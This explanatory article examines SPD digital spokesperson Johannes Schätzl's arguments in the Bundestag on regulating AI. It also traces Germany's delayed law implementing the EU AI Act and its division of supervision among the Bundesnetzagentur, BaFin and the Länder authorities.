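# Johannes Schätzl on putting the EU AI Act into German law and choosing a supervisory authority

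## Who Johannes Schätzl is, and why Germany's AI law came late

Johannes Schätzl is a Social Democratic (SPD) member of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and his parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy. He was born in 1993 in Hutthurm, near Passau in Lower Bavaria, and studied at the University of Passau. In 2021 he lost the Passau constituency to the conservative transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, but entered the Bundestag through the SPD's Bavarian list. He held 17th place on that list, according to the candidate archive Wen Wählen?'s *Archiv Bundestagswahl 2021*. His committee work has covered food and agriculture as well as digital affairs, and he already sat on the digital committee before the 2025 election. He was digital policy spokesperson by 29 October 2025, when the news service Table.Media gave him that title in *SPD warns of legal limitations to Dobrindt's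 cyber defense plans* (2025). A week later, his group's press release *Bürger:innen und Unternehmen werden von überflüssiger Bürokratie entlastet* (2025) named him as spokesperson of its working group on digital affairs and state modernisation.

In 2022 he also joined the advisory board of the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency in Bonn, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail and is now Germany's main AI supervisor. Members of the Bundestag and representatives of the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, sit on the board. He had therefore known the agency for some time when parliament gave it the AI role, though this alone doesn't show how he formed his view of it.

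Carolin Wagner, not Schätzl, was the SPD's rapporteur for the AI bill. Each group in the Bundestag appoints a rapporteur for a bill to negotiate the details with the other groups. Wagner was one of five members who signed the committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Schätzl was the SPD's rapporteur for the German law on NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, according to a release by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion. Both spoke when the Bundestag first debated the AI bill on 20 March 2026, as did a third Social Democrat, Matthias David Mieves.

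### The AI Act and the need for a German law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and they must show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at an artificial image. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces few new obligations. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind today's chatbots, and the European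 Commission supervises those itself.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, unlike a directive, which each national parliament first has to turn into its own law. A German company therefore has to obey the AI Act whether or not the Bundestag has done anything. But the Act leaves member states to choose the authorities that enforce it, and a German authority needs a basis in German law before it can issue orders or fines. Each state has to name at least one market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products in use or on sale and can demand changes, order withdrawal or impose fines. Each also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private testing bodies that certify certain AI systems. One of the market surveillance authorities has to serve as the country's single point of contact.

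The implementing act puts the EU AI Act into German law. Its core is a new statute, the act on AI market surveillance and innovation promotion (KI-MIG). Germany's federal system makes implementation harder, because the Länder run many of the existing market surveillance offices and the constitution limits what the federal government can take away from them.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The bans came first, on 2 February 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and the rules on penalties took effect the same day. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but the EU moved the dates.

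Germany was not the only member state to miss the August 2025 deadline. The bans were still binding on companies, but Germany had no authority responsible for enforcing them and no notifying authority through which German testing bodies could win approval. The Bundesnetzagentur filled part of the gap by giving advice. By March 2026 it was running a service desk to help companies with the AI Act, as the digital minister told parliament, although the law that would make it a supervisor was only at its first reading.

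### From the first hearing to the Federal Law Gazette

Germany began work early. The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on implementing the AI Act on 15 May 2024, six days before the EU's member states gave the act their final approval. In September 2024 the government of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP, had an outline of the implementing act with the Bundesnetzagentur at its centre. That choice, the most important in the later law, therefore dates from a government that included the Greens.

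That coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, before any bill had reached the Bundestag. Germany voted on 23 February 2025. The conservative CDU/CSU and the SPD then formed a government under Friedrich Merz, which took office on 6 May 2025 with a new ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation. Its minister, Karsten Wildberger, took over work on the AI law less than three months before the EU's deadline.

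The ministry's draft is dated 11 September 2025, 40 days after the deadline. The Greens, now in opposition, introduced a motion to speed things up and asked for a government bill before the end of 2025, but the cabinet didn't adopt one until February 2026. Accounts differ on whether this was on the 10th or the 11th. The 11th is more likely because it was a Wednesday, the cabinet's usual meeting day.

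From then on the government hurried. A German government bill goes first to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the governments of the Länder, and the Bundesrat normally has six weeks to comment before the Bundestag receives the text. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reached the Bundesrat on 13 February, so the six weeks ran until 27 March. But the Bundesregierung's bill of 9 March 2026 reached the Bundestag well before then, and the first reading took place on 20 March, a week before the Bundesrat adopted its opinion. The constitution allows this for bills that the government has marked as especially urgent. The Bundesregierung (2026) sent the Bundesrat's opinion to parliament, with its own reply, in a paper dated 1 April.

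The digital committee heard experts on 23 March, three days after the first reading. As lead committee, it finished work on the bill on 10 June, when it and five other committees (interior, legal affairs, budget, labour and culture) voted. Among other changes, they recommended requiring the government to review the new supervisory structure within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by early 2028, and again within three years. The plenary voted the next evening, shortly before 10 p.m.

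After the vote the text went back to the Bundesrat, and Hamburg's voting record lists it for the session of 10 July (Hamburger Senat, 2026). The law is dated 22 July, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 28 July as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Its opening formula mentions only the Bundestag's adoption, whereas laws that need the Bundesrat's consent also mention that consent there. The Länder could therefore have slowed the law down by objecting, but they had no veto. It entered into force in late July, almost two years after the AI Act and just under a year after the deadline.

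### The vote of 11 June 2026

The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD passed the bill on its own. Heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports that the far-right AfD, the Greens and the left-wing party Die Linke all voted against it in the plenary. There is some doubt about Die Linke's vote, since the party had abstained in the digital committee a day earlier, while the AfD and the Greens had opposed the bill.

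The official minutes do not show whether Die Linke abstained or voted no. The Bundestag (2026) recorded only that it adopted the AI bill as amended by the committee, together with a resolution, and gave no breakdown by group. Die Linke abstained in five of the six committees and voted no in the labour committee, so a switch to a no in the plenary is quite possible. Only heise online describes the vote itself. Die Linke certainly did not support the bill, and neither an abstention nor a no would have changed the result.

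The same evening, the Bundestag rejected the Greens' motion for a faster bill. The motion was already out of date, since the year in which the Greens had wanted a bill was long over. Two motions by Die Linke also failed, one on the social risks of AI and one against automated biometric recognition in public spaces.

### Who lost the time

The time between the steps helps show how much of the delay came with the change of government and how many months the new coalition lost afterwards.

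| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the old coalition to new government | 6 November 2024 to 6 May 2025 | 6 months |
| New government to ministry draft | 6 May to 11 September 2025 | 4 months |
| Ministry draft to cabinet decision | 11 September 2025 to 10 or 11 February 2026 | 5 months |
| Cabinet decision to first reading | 10 or 11 February to 20 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| First reading to final vote | 20 March to 11 June 2026 | 12 weeks |
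| Final vote to publication | 11 June to 28 July 2026 | 7 weeks |

The new government could hardly have met the deadline. The bill took ten and a half months to go from ministry draft to publication, and Wildberger had less than three. At the same pace, a draft finished on the day the old coalition collapsed would also have missed the deadline, becoming law in late September 2025.

By a rough count, the change of government explains about half of the law's delay. Without the six months between the two governments, and with everything else unchanged, the law would have been published in late January 2026, still almost six months past the deadline. The true share may be somewhat larger, because a new ministry also has to find staff and take over files from other departments. But the longest stage after May 2025 was the five months in which a written draft waited for a cabinet decision, and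 that wait began more than half a year after the election.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the AI Act. Wildberger did not use this to excuse Germany's delay, though a government might reasonably hesitate to legislate while EU rules are changing. He told the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 that Germany wanted improvements at EU level, but that the regulation already in force required it to name its authorities regardless, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026). If so, the same requirement already applied in autumn 2025.

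The minister began that speech with the story of a founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company because, he said, the legal framework in the United States was faster and implementation simpler. He promised companies quick legal clarity, but did not mention that the government was already seven and a half months late with the law meant to provide it.

In March 2026 the Greens accused the coalition of being more than half a year late, and they were right about the delay. Their criticism is weaker for the period before November 2024, when they were in government and the work had got no further than an outline. The SPD is in an even weaker position to blame others because it was in both coalitions, although it did not run the ministry in charge from May 2025.

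Industry also wanted the law. On the day of the vote, the digital business association Bitkom welcomed a legal framework that companies had long been waiting for, in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). AfD speaker Robin Jünger objected to the new bureaucracy, which he put at 43 federal posts and more than 13 million euros a year for the federal government, plus 33 million for the Länder. By the final vote, the federal figure stood at 15.9 million, heise online reported, citing the National Regulatory Control Council, the independent body that checks the cost of German laws.

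Schätzl also spoke in the March debate, arguing that innovation and protection belong together. He did not address the delay in that speech, and he is not known to have explained it or answered the Greens' charge elsewhere, so neither Wildberger's reasoning nor any coalition defence of the timetable can be attributed to him.

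## Schätzl's case that protection and innovation belong together

Schätzl spoke eighth in the debate of 20 March 2026 and spent little of his speech on the bill itself. He said an implementing act deals with banal questions about who checks compliance and how the rules work in practice. He wanted a wider discussion of AI, and most of his speech, printed in the minutes of the Bundestag (2026), defends the European way of regulating it.

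Schätzl argues that AI can save lives but also deeply affects how people live, so Europe has to set the standards. AI can also discriminate, work in ways nobody can follow, and put a great deal of power in a few hands. He contrasts the United States, where the market dominates, and China, where the state does, with Europe, which combines innovation with protection. He expects trust to be Europe's competitive advantage, because people will adopt technology they trust. He also argues that clever regulation need not block innovation and that deregulation does not guarantee it.

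Schätzl cited no studies or figures for any of this. Parts of his argument are value judgements that need none, but his claims about trust and innovation are predictions that evidence can support or contradict.

### A cancer diagnosis and European standards

Schätzl took up an example from an earlier speaker, Marvin Schulz of the CDU/CSU, who had predicted that AI would soon decode the language of pigs and cows and turn half the chamber vegetarian. Schätzl said he would move the example from the pigsty to the hospital, and asked members to imagine an AI system that helps diagnose cancer. It analyses medical images and gives an assessment that influences the choice of therapy.

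Most of the speakers agreed that AI has medical benefits. Schulz warned that anyone who blocks AI blocks the medicine of the future, and Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens cited headlines about detecting more than 1,000 diseases 20 years earlier. How many lives such systems save is an empirical question. Finding more tumours early helps only if early treatment works better, and false alarms lead to needless biopsies. But the example is a good argument for standards of some kind, because a patient can't check the software, and a doctor who has come to rely on it may miss its mistakes.

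It is less clear that Europe itself has to set the standards. Carolin Wagner, the SPD's rapporteur, pointed out that the AI Act covers applications used in the EU even when American corporations develop them. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, warned that if Europe regulates every risk away in advance, others will set the standards and Europe will lose the chance to build in its own values. Both can be right, because they meant different kinds of standard. Europe can use its large market to impose legal conditions on foreign sellers, but the companies that build the leading models make many decisions about how those models behave long before a regulator sees them. Schätzl's claim is therefore strong for legal standards, but to influence the technology itself, Europe also needs successful companies. He seemed to accept this when he ended by asking how Germany could become a technological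 leader.

### Discrimination, opacity and power

Schätzl named these risks in a single sentence. Sonja Lemke of Die Linke had already explained the first one, saying that AI systems adopt and amplify any racist or sexist prejudices in their training data. A welfare office that uses such a system then disadvantages the people least able to contest a decision, and the system learns to keep doing so. Lenhard gave everyday examples of opacity, such as a bank that refuses a loan because of an algorithm and does not have to explain why to the customer.

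The AI Act addresses both problems through its duties for high-risk systems, which include examining the training data for bias. Lemke called the act an important step but said it would remain toothless without real enforcement, which she said takes more than companies' own assessments and risk reports. She wanted companies to disclose their algorithms and training data. Her criticism of self-assessment has some force, since for most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers check their own systems without an outside testing body. Much then depends on how well the authorities check afterwards.

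Schätzl's argument works less well for the risk of concentrated power. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models, but it does not limit how much of the market a company may control or who may own it. The EU has competition law and the Digital Markets Act for that. Franziska Brantner of the Greens shared his worry and named Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. She called the AI Act a first line of defence but said Europe could not win the struggle with rules alone and also needed its own products, more capital and a state that buys from European companies. Neither Schätzl's speech nor the bill before parliament contained a remedy for this risk.

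### The market in America, the state in China

Schätzl's contrast is too neat as a description of the world. Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and several American states have passed AI laws. Chinese companies compete hard with one another, though under close state supervision. The contrast works better as a statement of what Europe should avoid, but a middle course can still fail economically, which worried his coalition partners and the AfD.

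Wildberger's story of the Munich founder whose first customer was American is the most concrete evidence anyone offered on this point, but it is weak evidence against the AI Act. The founder's product makes production processes up to 20 per cent more efficient, and such software is not normally high-risk unless it is a safety component or manages workers. The high-risk duties also did not yet apply to anyone in March 2026. Wildberger did not say which German or European rule was the obstacle. It may have been data protection law or slow procurement, and neither would change if the EU relaxed the AI Act.

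Schulz said the only great danger of AI was leaving it to others. Hansjörg Durz, also of the CDU/CSU, spoke after Schätzl and similarly said that Germans talk too often about the risks of AI, while the greatest danger is being left behind. He said AI needed clear guardrails and that Europe was the right level to set them, but that the AI Act was not yet friendly enough to innovation.

The coalition wanted both innovation and protection but disagreed about which danger was greater. Falling behind in AI would mean losing jobs and influence across the country, while a biased hiring system harms particular people who may never find out why they were rejected. Schätzl's phrase about thinking innovation and protection together does not help much when a rule serves one at the expense of the other.

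### Whether trust wins markets

Schätzl's economic argument depends on trust. He said that "technologies that people really trust will prevail" and that this would be Europe's competitive advantage. That is true only if regulation creates trust, trust leads people to buy, and European companies gain more from this than their rivals.

The first step has some support. Wagner told the Bundestag that in a recent study, which she did not name, 80 per cent of respondents favoured mandatory checks of AI systems by independent bodies. That is good evidence that people want checks, but not that they would trust a system more once it had passed one, or choose it over a cheaper or more capable system that had not.

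Some of the evidence against the second step comes from Schätzl himself. On 24 June 2026 he questioned Chancellor Friedrich Merz about Chinese components in mobile networks, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). Merz had promised to keep them out of future 6G networks. Schätzl asked whether it would be a mistake not to start reducing their share now, whenever operators replace antennas, since many components will stay in use in the next generation. He put the Chinese manufacturers' share at over 60 per cent and noted that drone defence might one day run over the same network. Merz shared the concern and said the government was working on a security strategy for infrastructure.

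If trust decided which technology prevails, that share should have been much lower after years of public warnings. The operators presumably cared more about price and performance, and their customers never see the components. The question was not about AI rules, but it shows Schätzl asking the state to act where buyers had not chosen the technology he considered trustworthy. In March he was more optimistic about trust.

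AI can have the same problem, because the people who have to trust a system are often not the ones who buy it. Lemke attacked North Rhine-Westphalia's use of software from Palantir, the American data analysis company, but a state government can buy such software whether or not the people whose data it analyses trust it. Job applicants do not choose the employer's screening software either. Trust should have more influence on which consumer products people buy, yet the best-known chatbots in Germany are American. Ruben Rupp of the AfD interrupted Wagner to say that Germany buys everything from the United States because of laws like this one. He exaggerated and offered no evidence that the laws were the cause, but the success of foreign suppliers in Europe counts against the idea that buyers will wait for a more trustworthy European product.

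The third step is the hardest to defend. The AI Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so an American company that meets its requirements can benefit from any trust the act creates among European customers as much as a German one can. European firms would gain an advantage only if they complied more cheaply or earlier than foreign rivals, or if customers outside Europe came to value compliance with EU rules.

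Wildberger made a narrower and more plausible version of the claim before Schätzl spoke. He called safety "our moat" and said trustworthiness was becoming a decisive competitive advantage, especially in regulated fields such as health care, public administration and industry. The argument holds up well for Schätzl's own example of cancer diagnosis, because a hospital answers for its mistakes and has good reason to pay for a tested system. It is much weaker for a general chatbot that people try because it is free and useful.

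### What counts as clever regulation

Schätzl offered his formula about deregulation as a principle for the EU's negotiations on changing the AI Act, and Lenhard joined the SPD in applauding it. The formula is correct, because removing rules does not create researchers, computing power or investors, and some rules help a market by making clear what companies have to do. But it rules out only two extreme positions, that deregulation always produces innovation and that even clever rules always prevent it. Rejecting these leaves almost all of the parties' disagreements about specific rules unresolved.

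The AfD came closest to the extremes. Robin Jünger wanted Germany to do only the minimum EU law requires, and Rupp called for a radical clear-cut at the EU. Alexander Arpaschi, who spoke just before Schätzl, mocked the idea that regulation could lead to innovation.

Jünger's party was generally hostile to Brussels, but his own complaint about bureaucracy was more specific. He objected that the same authorities would decide what counts as high-risk, check compliance and punish violations, while companies wrote impact assessments and waited for decisions. He was largely wrong about the first part, since the AI Act itself lists the high-risk uses and the provider makes the initial classification. Authorities also commonly both inspect and fine companies, which can then go to court. His remarks on the regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms can test AI systems before selling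 them, were better founded. He asked how anyone could create posts for a laboratory that nobody had planned. The government presented the sandboxes as its main help for innovators, but the European Commission had not yet laid down the detailed rules for them.

Wagner made a stronger claim than Schätzl. She said that innovations that serve people will not fail because of regulation, and that if they do fail, they do not serve people. No evidence could count against that claim, because any useful product that a bad rule stopped would be defined as not useful. Schätzl said, more carefully, that clever regulation does not automatically get in the way. That leaves room for rules that do, so Wagner's claim should not be read into his speech.

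Schätzl did not say how to recognise a clever rule. Durz also called for clever regulation, by which he meant a simpler AI Act and a single contact point for companies. Lenhard wanted to add a condition that sandboxes select projects that serve the public good. Schätzl's principle gives no reason to prefer one proposal to the other. A usable test would have to compare the harm a rule prevents with what it costs, and include whether a small company can comply without hiring a law firm. Schätzl came closest to a test when he said that what counts in supervision is whether it works in practice.

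He also said that Germany's implementation would decide whether innovation succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his description of the bill as dealing with banal questions, and it overstates what a national law can do, because the duties in the AI Act are the same in every member state. A national law can help companies get faster answers and better advice, which matters to a start-up, but it cannot change what a provider of diagnostic software has to prove.

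### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act itself through the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's main reason for delaying the high-risk duties was that technical standards were late. These standards turn general duties, such as keeping a system accurate and robust, into specifications for engineers, and a company that follows them can presume that it meets the legal requirement. Without them, companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed method. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, or by a set date at the latest, but the European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

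| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change became law in time to replace the first original date, so as of December 2026 providers do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The EU also extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Wagner had supported such a ban in the March debate, after the case of the television presenter Collien Fernandes. Others had spread altered images of her online for years.

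Schätzl's cancer example falls in the second row of the table because diagnostic software of this kind is a medical device. Its providers have an extra year to meet the specific duties on training data and human oversight. Patients have some protection in the meantime because medical device law already requires testing.

The delay is a good test of his principle, because it can be defended as clever regulation or attacked as deregulation. Durz thanked Wildberger for persistent negotiating that had already brought relief for industry and smaller firms. Lenhard accused the government of trying to weaken protection in Brussels because the big technology companies wanted it. Lemke said a delay suited the government, which could go on introducing high-risk systems in the meantime. The act partly supports her point, because it largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin,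 unless the provider significantly changes their design, and it gives systems intended for public authorities until 2030. Her other complaint, that the package would allow companies to train AI on personal data without consent, concerned a separate bill on data protection.

A delay makes sense where companies have no standards to work with, but keeping logs and telling users about a system's limits depend much less on a finished technical standard than proving its accuracy does. The EU could have postponed only the duties that needed standards, which would have done more to combine innovation and protection than postponing all the duties.

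In March, Schätzl took no side on any of this, including the new dates, which the EU had not yet settled. He told Wildberger he trusted him to weigh matters rightly, then stated his principle.

### His other statements

The March speech is Schätzl's main known statement on the AI Act. He also spoke in the Bundestag (2025) on 16 September 2025, when it debated the new digital ministry's first budget, and in spring 2026, when it discussed the government's data centre strategy. Both subjects relate to AI, but neither debate was about the rules for it.

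Parliament returned to the tension he described on 25 September 2026, when it debated AI regulation at the Greens' request. The Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) summed up the debate as being about whether German developers have enough freedom and what becomes of the state's promise of protection. The Greens followed with a motion on limiting the risks of highly capable AI systems, and Hausding's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) announced its first reading for 13 November. Schätzl has no known position on the motion, and his March speech gives little indication of what he might think of it. The risks he listed there concern unfair or opaque decisions and who controls the technology, and he did not discuss dangers that might arise from the abilities of the most advanced systems.

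## Choosing the Bundesnetzagentur as main supervisor

In his March speech Schätzl called the bill's questions banal, but he also expected its implementation to decide whether innovation succeeds. Industry leaned towards the second view. When the cabinet adopted the bill in February, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said it would determine whether the AI Act became an innovation project or a bureaucracy project in Germany. His reason, given in Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), was that Germany already had a complex set of authorities, with responsibilities spread across the federal government, the Länder and individual sectors.

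According to the Bundestag minutes, Schätzl described the bill as relying on several authorities working together, with the Bundesnetzagentur coordinating them, and he found this understandable. But he wanted parliament to look closely at whether it could define responsibilities more clearly, combine procedures and avoid duplicate structures. He said that whether supervision works in practice matters more than who is formally responsible.

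In December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, his parliamentary group called for a simpler arrangement, with one strong authority and no scattered powers. Other members signed that call, so it doesn't show that Schätzl held the stricter view or later gave it up. Each of his three tasks would also make the network work more like a single authority, but he accepted the network as a starting point and did not say how much parliament should change it.

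### How the law divides the work

Under § 2(1) of the Bundesregierung's bill, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority for AI unless the law names another. Parliament kept this rule. Schätzl spoke of a coordinating role, but the agency itself supervises AI in much of the private economy. It took on the job on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

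There are large exceptions to the Bundesnetzagentur's role. Under § 2(2), an authority that already supervises products such as toys, lifts or medical devices under EU safety law also supervises the AI in them. Most of these authorities belong to the Länder. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, covers AI directly connected with regulated financial business at the 25 kinds of firm and institution listed in § 2(3), from banks and insurers to crypto services. This includes large banks that the European Central Bank otherwise supervises.

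The Länder also supervise AI that their own public bodies use (§ 2(6)) and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising (§ 2(8)). A separate chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles sensitive state uses such as policing.

§ 3 follows the same pattern for notifying authorities. Authorities that already approve testing bodies for a type of product now also do so for the AI in it. No such authority existed for biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) takes on the task until Germany names an authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

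The coordination centre in § 5 is meant to help other authorities with complex decisions and to work towards common answers to legal questions that concern all of them. The Bundesnetzagentur is also the single point of contact (§ 6) and runs the central complaints office (§ 8), where anyone can complain about a breach of the AI Act. If another authority is responsible, the office forwards the complaint and tells the sender where it went.

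The rules on helping companies are in §§ 12 to 14. The agency must offer guidance and training, particularly for small firms and start-ups. It can also assess for a public body whether a specific system counts as high-risk, if the responsible ministry covers the cost. The AI Act obliges authorities to answer small firms' queries, but § 12 does not expressly entitle companies to the same kind of individual assessment, which is often what a start-up needs most.

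The agency must run at least one regulatory sandbox. The AI Act gives small firms priority access to it, and § 13 adds universities, research institutes and their spin-offs.

§ 14 covers tests outside the sandbox, in which a provider tries out a high-risk system under real conditions before selling it. The provider submits a plan, and the authority approves it if the conditions of the AI Act are met. If the provider hears nothing for 30 days, the plan counts as approved. The AI Act lets each country decide whether silence counts as approval, and Germany chose the faster option.

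### Who supervises what: three examples

Schätzl's cancer diagnosis system and two other systems from the March debate illustrate how the division works.

| System | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis software in a hospital | The Land's authority for medical devices | The software is a medical device (§ 2(2)) |
| Credit scoring at a bank | BaFin | Lending is regulated financial business (§ 2(3)) |
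| Hiring tool at a private company | Bundesnetzagentur | No exception applies (§ 2(1)) |

The new main supervisor is therefore not responsible for Schätzl's own example. A Land office checks the software, and the Bundesnetzagentur helps only if that office asks or if a patient complains to the wrong place. § 2(6) also applies to a university hospital, because it is a public body of the Land. The office that supervises medical devices may then differ from the one that supervises the Land's own use of AI.

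The bank can also have two supervisors. BaFin supervises its credit scoring, but if the bank buys a hiring tool, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises that tool because it has no direct connection with lending. If the bank buys its scoring system from a credit agency that BaFin doesn't supervise, § 2 also appears to split supervision of that system, with the Bundesnetzagentur supervising the seller and BaFin supervising the bank's use of it.

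The split affects people less when they complain than when their rights are enforced. The loan applicant and the job applicant can both complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without knowing which authority is responsible. Both may be entitled under the AI Act to an explanation of the part the system played in the decision, and § 15(2) allows fines of up to 50,000 euros if the bank or employer doesn't give one. But BaFin enforces this right against the bank and the Bundesnetzagentur against the employer, so the two need to agree on what counts as a sufficient explanation. The cancer patient has no such right, because it covers only the uses listed in the act, not AI in products.

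Under § 11(7), a maker of medical software or a bank has to obey an order while challenging it, but the section contains no such rule for hiring tools.

### What parliament changed

The coordination centre first appeared in the ministry draft. The KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, welcomed it in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) as the first clear contact for business, especially start-ups and smaller firms, but asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy. The cabinet bill kept the centre and gave it a mostly reactive role. Parliament changed the bill in June, and the Bundestag's committee report can be used to check those changes against Schätzl's three tasks.

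Parliament made the most progress on clarifying responsibilities. The cabinet bill had left unclear who would supervise AI used by insurance brokers, mortgage brokers and similar businesses, which answer to chambers of commerce or local trade offices rather than to BaFin. The committee gave this task to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency must also publish contact details for all the authorities on its website, and the committee suggested presenting them as a chart. This will help companies find the right authority, but a chart is necessary only because there are so many authorities.

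The changes did less to combine procedures. The centre may now offer training and inspection advice on its own initiative, whereas the cabinet bill required it to wait for requests. It also gets a committee in which federal and Land authorities discuss real cases, so that an office in Bavaria and one in Hamburg reach similar conclusions. But the advice and the committee's discussions are non-binding, and a company that deals with two authorities still has to go through two procedures.

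Parliament changed little about duplicate structures. It kept every supervisor named in the cabinet bill and added the federal-Länder committee. It also added a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as power supply, though the AI Act requires this register anyway. The largest simplification came from the EU's Digital Omnibus, which moved machinery into a different part of the AI Act. AI requirements for machines will therefore come mainly through machinery law.

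In the Bundestag's resolution of 11 June, the coalition said Germany should continue to pursue a one-stop shop "within the federal order". The law has a single contact, as Durz had wanted, but only for questions and complaints, not for decisions.

The June changes also reflect Schätzl's test of whether supervision works in practice, though nothing shows that he was responsible for this. The SPD group told the committee that authorities and companies had tried out the law in a practical check, and that the federal-Länder committee was a response to the problems they found. In its later review, the government has to consider what companies think of the structure, whether authorities have enough staff and equipment, and how consumer groups and unions see it. The resolution also calls on the Bundesnetzagentur to develop measures for the quality of its advice, and the digital committee will consult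 outside experts every six months.

Most of the listed criteria would measure how satisfied people are with the authorities. None covers how many systems the authorities inspected, how long complaints took or how many violations they found and corrected. The government can add such figures and should, since companies can be satisfied with a supervisor simply because it leaves them alone.

Schätzl is not known to have spoken in the final debate. The official Bundestag minutes for 11 June list the decisions but not the speakers, so they do not show whether he did. His group judged the changes positively in committee the day before, but he himself is not known to have said whether parliament had completed the tasks he set it.

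### Why there is no single authority

After the vote, the opposition and civil society warned of a muddled federal division of powers, as heise online reported. The Greens had told the committee that the supervisory structure was too weak and lacked clear responsibilities. They asked for uniform and simple cooperation between the federal government and the Länder, a shared digital platform for the authorities, and binding deadlines for complaints. They also wanted the government to examine whether one independent body could coordinate supervision of all EU digital laws.

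The AfD counted six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder in this patchwork. The six are presumably the federal bodies listed in the bill's section on costs: the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin, the BSI, the federal data protection commissioner, the workplace safety institute and an IT office for the security services. Of these, only the Bundesnetzagentur and BaFin have broad powers to supervise AI on the market. The count of 16 is probably too low, since one Land can have different offices for medical devices, media and its own administration.

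The patchwork comes partly from the EU's AI Act, which assigns AI in regulated products to the existing product authorities and AI in finance to the financial supervisors, unless a country arranges things differently. This is sensible, because if the Bundesnetzagentur supervised the AI in a medical device, the manufacturer would answer to one authority for the device and another for its software. A single AI authority would be simpler for a company that sells hiring tools, but a company that makes medical scanners would face the kind of duplicate structure Schätzl wanted to avoid.

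Industry's complaint about the coordination centre is harder to answer, because the centre can't issue binding decisions. If two Land offices judge the same diagnostic software differently, it can only try to get them to agree, and the manufacturer may have to go to court for a final answer. Inspection advice and case discussions should make such conflicts rarer, but they don't resolve the ones that still occur.

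The government's reason for not centralising further was constitutional. Under Germany's Basic Law, the Länder generally carry out federal laws through their own administrations, and a federal agency can't simply give orders to a Land office. The committee relied on the same division of powers when it exempted the Länder's own administration from the new register.

This argument is strong for the Länder's own use of AI and for any power to overrule their offices. It is weaker for private companies, because the Basic Law allows the federal parliament to create federal authorities in fields where it can legislate, and the law already puts the Bundesnetzagentur in charge of supervising AI hiring tools throughout the country. The Länder could also pool their work voluntarily. They already run a joint office in Bonn that approves testing bodies for medical devices, and a similar office for AI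 in products would reduce the patchwork without moving power to the federal government.

### Costs, posts and the staffing gap

The cabinet bill puts the yearly cost to public administration at 49 million euros. About two thirds of this falls on the Länder and municipalities. The federal estimates show where the new work arises:

| Federal body | New posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | 12.5 million euros |
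| BSI | 13 | 2.5 million euros |
| IT office for the security services (ZITiS) | 8 | 1.5 million euros |
| Workplace safety institute (BAuA), from 2027 | 5 | 1.0 million euros |
| Data protection commissioner | not stated | 1.0 million euros |

The column totals more than the 15.9 million euros the bill gives as the federal share, mostly because it includes overheads. BaFin is not listed because the firms it supervises pay for its work. The 43 posts that Robin Jünger of the AfD criticised in March are only those at the Bundesnetzagentur, and the stated federal total is at least 69. About ten of the 43 are for general administration, which leaves 33 for AI supervision, advice, the sandbox and the coordination centre.

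These figures show what is needed, but the money is not guaranteed. Under the bill, the ministries are supposed to cover the posts within their own budgets, with the details left to later budget talks. In March, Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur as the central contact and complaints office, but said it needed proper resources because a bottleneck protects nobody. In June, her group put forward a motion asking for enough posts and for the agency to fill them promptly, but the coalition and the AfD voted it down in committee.

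By August the concern looked justified. The journalist Friederike Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, despite its new tasks under the AI Act and other EU digital laws. The gap between the agency's staff and its calculated need had become huge.

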